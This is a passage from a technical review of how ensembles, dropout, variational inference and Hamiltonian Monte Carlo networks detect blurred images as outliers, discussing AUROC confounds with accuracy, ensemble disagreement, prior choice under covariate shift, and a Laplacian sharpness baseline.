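On CIFAR-10, the single network detected blur better than the ensemble, dropout and plain SVI. Fragility is a plausible explanation, because single networks usually lose more accuracy under corruption than ensembles do. Splitting AUROC between correctly labelled and mislabelled pictures gives a rough limit on the size of this effect. In the extreme case, where correctly labelled blurred pictures look exactly like clean ones (A_right = 0.5) and mislabelled ones are always detected (A_wrong = 1), each percentage point of lost accuracy adds half a point of AUROC.

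In Zamyatin and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 at severity 5, the deep ensemble was 1.7 percentage points more accurate than a single network, and dropout was 2.0 points more accurate. If Krishnan and Tickoo's networks differed by similar amounts, the extra mistakes would account for these shares of the single network's lead:

| Single network compared with | Lead in AUROC on blur | Most that the extra mistakes could add |
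|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1.7 points | 0.9 points |
| MC dropout | 4.7 points | 1.0 points |

Plain SVI trailed by 6.5 points. The same explanation would require SVI to label 13 percentage points more of the blurred pictures correctly than the single network did, which seems unlikely. The calculation leaves out differences in confidence on pictures that both methods label correctly, so fragility in a wider sense could explain more of the gap.

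Two other results suggest that it was not the main cause. The single network also beat the ensemble, dropout and plain SVI when the outliers were house numbers, for which no label is correct. And temperature scaling lowered SVI's AUROC on blur by 4.8 points, although it should hardly change which labels the method chooses. How a method distributes its confidence between clean and blurred images can evidently change AUROC even when accuracy barely changes.

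### Whether an ensemble's disagreement is informative

An ensemble's lead may not come from its members' disagreement, even if it isn't due to fragility. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) studied ensembles of five networks, using ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Their shifted data included new test sets that other researchers had collected in the same way as the originals, images of the CIFAR-10 classes from another source, and artificially corrupted images.

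They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as one minus the sum of its squared probabilities. For an ensemble, this splits into the average uncertainty of the members and their disagreement:

$$1 - \sum_k \bar{p}_k^2 = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Big( 1 - \sum_k p_{m,k}^2 \Big) + \sum_k \mathrm{Var}_m(p_{m,k})$$

If two networks predict (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) for the same image, the uncertainty of their averaged prediction, measured as one minus the sum of squared probabilities, is 0.546. Of this, 0.185 is the average uncertainty of the individual networks and 0.361 comes from the disagreement between them.

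Disagreement was higher on shifted pictures than on familiar ones, as others had found. But the individual members were also less certain on shifted pictures, and less certain networks tend to disagree more on any picture. Abe and colleagues therefore compared familiar and shifted pictures with the same average uncertainty across members. They fitted one curve for familiar pictures and one for shifted pictures, each showing the expected disagreement at each level of average uncertainty, and measured the difference in area under the curves.

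The difference was about 1 percent in the two main examples. In most others it was a few percent or statistically insignificant, judged by shuffling the two groups 100 times and repeating the calculation. Almost all the extra disagreement on shifted images therefore came from the members' own uncertainty, which a single network also has.

Exact Bayesian inference can give a different result. Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 25 points between 0 and 5, then tested it between −5 and 0. Its uncertainty about the function was much higher in the test range, even where the data were equally noisy.

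The finding is less certain for corrupted images than for natural shifts. Results on artificial corruptions were inconsistent, and disagreement rose considerably for one architecture under the strongest Gaussian noise. Abe and colleagues give more weight to natural shifts, which is reasonable for their purpose but leaves more doubt about blur. Schweighofer and colleagues found that disagreement was the better signal at intermediate severities, which also suggests there are exceptions.

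Abe and colleagues then asked whether one larger network could replace the ensemble. They compared four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network:

| | Four ResNet-18 networks | One wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, newly collected CIFAR-10 pictures | 86.1% | 86.3% |

The two also improved on a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new images. Across 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, accuracy on clean images largely predicted accuracy on naturally shifted ones. Ensembles and MC dropout followed the same trend as single networks.

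Ovadia and colleagues had found that doubling the width of a CIFAR-10 network did not help under medium to strong corruption. The two results are compatible if the size and design of the larger network matter, and Abe and colleagues concede that matching an ensemble with one network is not always straightforward. Abe and colleagues compared accuracy, likelihood and calibration but not AUROC on blurred images, so it is plausible but unproven that a larger network would match an ensemble at detecting blur.

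Xia and Bouganis partly answer this question with their view that averaging several imperfect outlier scores cancels some of their errors. If they are right, an ensemble can detect outliers better even though the disagreement among its members has no special meaning.

### Near-exact Bayesian networks

These problems may arise only because ensembles, dropout and SVI approximate the Bayesian posterior badly. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which samples the posterior almost exactly if it runs long enough. HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle in a landscape defined by the posterior, with the most probable weights at the lowest points. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its path, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that makes the samples follow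 the posterior.

For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, this took as much computing as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. The table gives AUROCs for the resulting 720 sets of weights and a deep ensemble of 50 networks, both using the top probability as the score, and for two specialised detectors.

| Outliers | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
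| House numbers | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

HMC beat the ensemble on both sets, though only barely on CIFAR-100, and the Mahalanobis detector beat both by a larger margin. But on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, HMC was the least robust of the five methods that Izmailov and colleagues compared. It was five points more accurate than ordinary training on clean images, but under the strongest pixelation its accuracy was 44 percent, compared with 69 percent for ordinary training. They suggest that an approximate Bayesian method's good performance on corrupted data may be a sign of a poor approximation.

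A follow-up, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), proposes a mechanism. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with value zero. In a fully connected network, the first-layer weights for those pixels are multiplied by zero on every training image, so the data contain no information about them. Their posterior therefore equals their prior, and each sampled network has random values for these weights. Ordinary training with weight decay instead drives them to zero.

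If a corruption brightens the corners, the random weights start to matter. With a prior standard deviation of α, they add a random amount to each unit's input, with standard deviation

$$\alpha \sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

where the sum is over the pixels that used to be black. If α is 0.1 and the corruption sets 100 such pixels to 1, the standard deviation is 1. The trained weights of zero would add nothing.

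The same argument applies whenever all training images satisfy a linear equation, such as two pixels always being equal. The corresponding combination of weights then stays at its prior, and adding noise to an image breaks the equation. For a convolutional network, the equation must hold in every small patch, because the first layer applies the same weights to each patch.

Blur should not break them in a convolutional network. A patch of a blurred picture is a weighted average of nearby sharp patches, with weights that sum to one. If every sharp patch satisfies

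$$\sum_j \gamma_j z_j = \gamma_0$$

then so does the average, except near the borders and for small rounding errors. Yet Izmailov and colleagues report that the HMC networks were most vulnerable to both noise and blur. The mechanism in the first layer therefore explains the weakness under noise better than the weakness under blur. Something similar may happen in deeper layers, where units that are always zero on training pictures also leave weights unconstrained.

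Mean-field SVI partly avoids the problem because it gives each weight an independent Gaussian. It usually cannot keep one combination of weights at the prior while fitting the others to the data. In a fully connected network for handwritten digits, the accuracies were:

| Method | Clean | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.5% | 70.6% | 86.7% | 50.6% |
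| Mean-field SVI | 97.9% | 62.5% | 82.2% | 68.9% |
| HMC | 98.2% | 43.2% | 82.1% | 22.3% |

SVI was far more robust than HMC to noise and brightness but no better under motion blur, where ordinary training beat both. Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is trained in the ordinary way, which drives the unneeded weights towards zero.

The follow-up also tests a prior with little variance in directions where the training images barely vary. This prior made the HMC networks more robust and often competitive with deep ensembles, so the fault seems to lie largely in the usual prior and less in the averaging. Izmailov and colleagues also argue that a good representation of uncertainty should still allow useful predictions on an image that is only slightly unusual and clearly recognisable. By that standard, a high AUROC on mild blur could count against a method.

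### Whether uncertainty answers the right question

Li, Lu and colleagues object more broadly that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its labels is right, whereas a detector has to decide whether the picture came from a different source. A classifier can be unsure about an in-distribution picture or confident about an outlier. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier is rightly unsure about them even though they are in-distribution. With these photographs as the in-distribution group and ImageNet-OOD pictures as outliers, uncertainty scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures got about the same uncertainty as ordinary ImageNet pictures, so detection was close to guessing.

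Using a network's features instead of its predictions does not fully solve the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features of both ImageNet pictures and outliers, although a real detector would not have the outliers to train on. Even with the largest network they tried, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points short of perfect.

They also argue that, in principle, ensembles and Bayesian methods cannot help detect outliers. With unlimited training data, the posterior would shrink to a single set of weights and epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but outliers would still exist. They demonstrated this with a Gaussian distribution over the last-layer weights of a network with three classes: airplane, dog and truck. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and detection performance fell towards that of a network with fixed weights.

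The argument holds when the training data determine every weight, as they nearly do in a small last layer, but it does not hold in general. MNIST's corner pixels are always black, so the posterior for the weights attached to them stays the same as the prior, however many digits are in the training set. Networks drawn from the posterior can therefore still disagree about an image with bright corners. Whether uncertainty remains as the training set grows depends on the network and the prior.

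The objection is stronger for blur. Developers design architectures and training methods to keep predictions stable when an image changes but its label does not. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that using those same predictions to detect such a change works against this goal.

One reply is that users often need to know whether to trust a classifier's label, and the source of the picture matters only as a clue to that. On this view, uncertainty about the label is the right quantity to measure, and whether blurred pictures count as outliers matters less than whether uncertainty rises when the labels become unreliable. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) gives this view some support. It reports that feature-based detectors were better at finding outliers in medical images, but confidence-based ones were better at catching the classifier's own failures, and it suggests combining the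 two.

### Accuracy beside AUROC

The simplest check is to report accuracy on the blurred pictures next to AUROC at every severity. This takes no extra computing, because the same predictions provide both. When method A has a higher AUROC than method B, the accuracies suggest different explanations:

| A's accuracy on blurred pictures | What A's higher AUROC suggests |
|---|---|
| Higher than B's | Extra mistakes do not explain the lead. |
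| About the same | The lead probably comes from how A assigns uncertainty. |
| Lower than B's | Fragility may explain part or all of the lead. |

The comparison should also include accuracy on clean images, because a method that becomes less certain about those images can have a lower AUROC even if its uncertainty on blurred images stays the same.

A stronger check is to compare models of equal accuracy. The width or training time of a single network could be adjusted, using a separate set of images, until it is as accurate as the ensemble on both clean and blurred pictures. If the ensemble still has a higher detection score, averaging contributes something beyond accuracy; otherwise, a better single network would serve as well.

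When matching is impractical, one can compute AUROC separately for the blurred pictures that both methods label correctly and those that both mislabel. If one method leads in overall AUROC but in neither group, this suggests that the methods differ in accuracy. A method that leads only on the mislabelled pictures is better at flagging its failures, which is more useful than a lead only on the correctly labelled pictures, where flagging discards good labels.

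### Repeating the training

The models should also come from several training runs with different random seeds. If AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, and each method is trained five times, the difference between two methods' averages has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/5), or about 0.3 points. A lead of 2.1 points, like that of SVI with AvUC over the ensemble on blurred ImageNet, would be far larger than this error, but a lead of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance.

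For a deep ensemble, each repeat needs a new set of networks. Abe and colleagues saved computation by forming five ensembles from five networks, leaving out a different one each time. Any two of these ensembles share three of their four members, so their results will vary less than those of independent ensembles. If the order of two methods changes from run to run, we can reasonably conclude that the test cannot separate them.

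### A plain measure of sharpness

A blur test should also include a baseline that involves no neural network. The Laplacian compares each pixel of a greyscale picture with its four neighbours:

$$L(x,y) = I(x+1,y) + I(x-1,y) + I(x,y+1) + I(x,y-1) - 4I(x,y)$$

L is large at edges and in fine texture, and near zero in smooth areas. Its variance over the image measures sharpness, and the negative of this variance can serve as the outlier score.

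Gaussian blur at severity 5 leaves 17 percent of the contrast in stripes that repeat every 20 pixels, which reduces their contribution to the variance to about 3 percent of its original value. For 10-pixel stripes, the contribution falls to less than a millionth. This score would probably detect heavy blur very well and make most of its mistakes on sharp pictures of smooth things such as clear sky. The clean pictures need the same resizing and compression as the blurred ones, since the Laplacian is very sensitive to both.

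If the sharpness score (the variance of the image's Laplacian) detects blur at least as well as the best network, a high AUROC on blur is no evidence that a detector needs good uncertainty estimates. A developer who only wants to catch blurred pictures should use the sharpness score, which takes very little compute. If the network does better, its predictions must contain information about blur that the sharpness score misses. The comparison should also include Gaussian noise. Noise raises the variance of the Laplacian, so the sharpness score would tend to rank noisy pictures as less likely to be corrupted than clean ones, while predictive entropy detects both noise and blur.

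The baseline also allows a more direct test of uncertainty, which is to group pictures blurred at the same severity by sharpness and measure how well entropy separates the classifier's wrong labels from its right ones within each group. An AUROC well above 0.5 would mean that entropy still identifies the pictures the classifier can no longer recognise, while a value near 0.5 would mean that it mainly responds to the blur.
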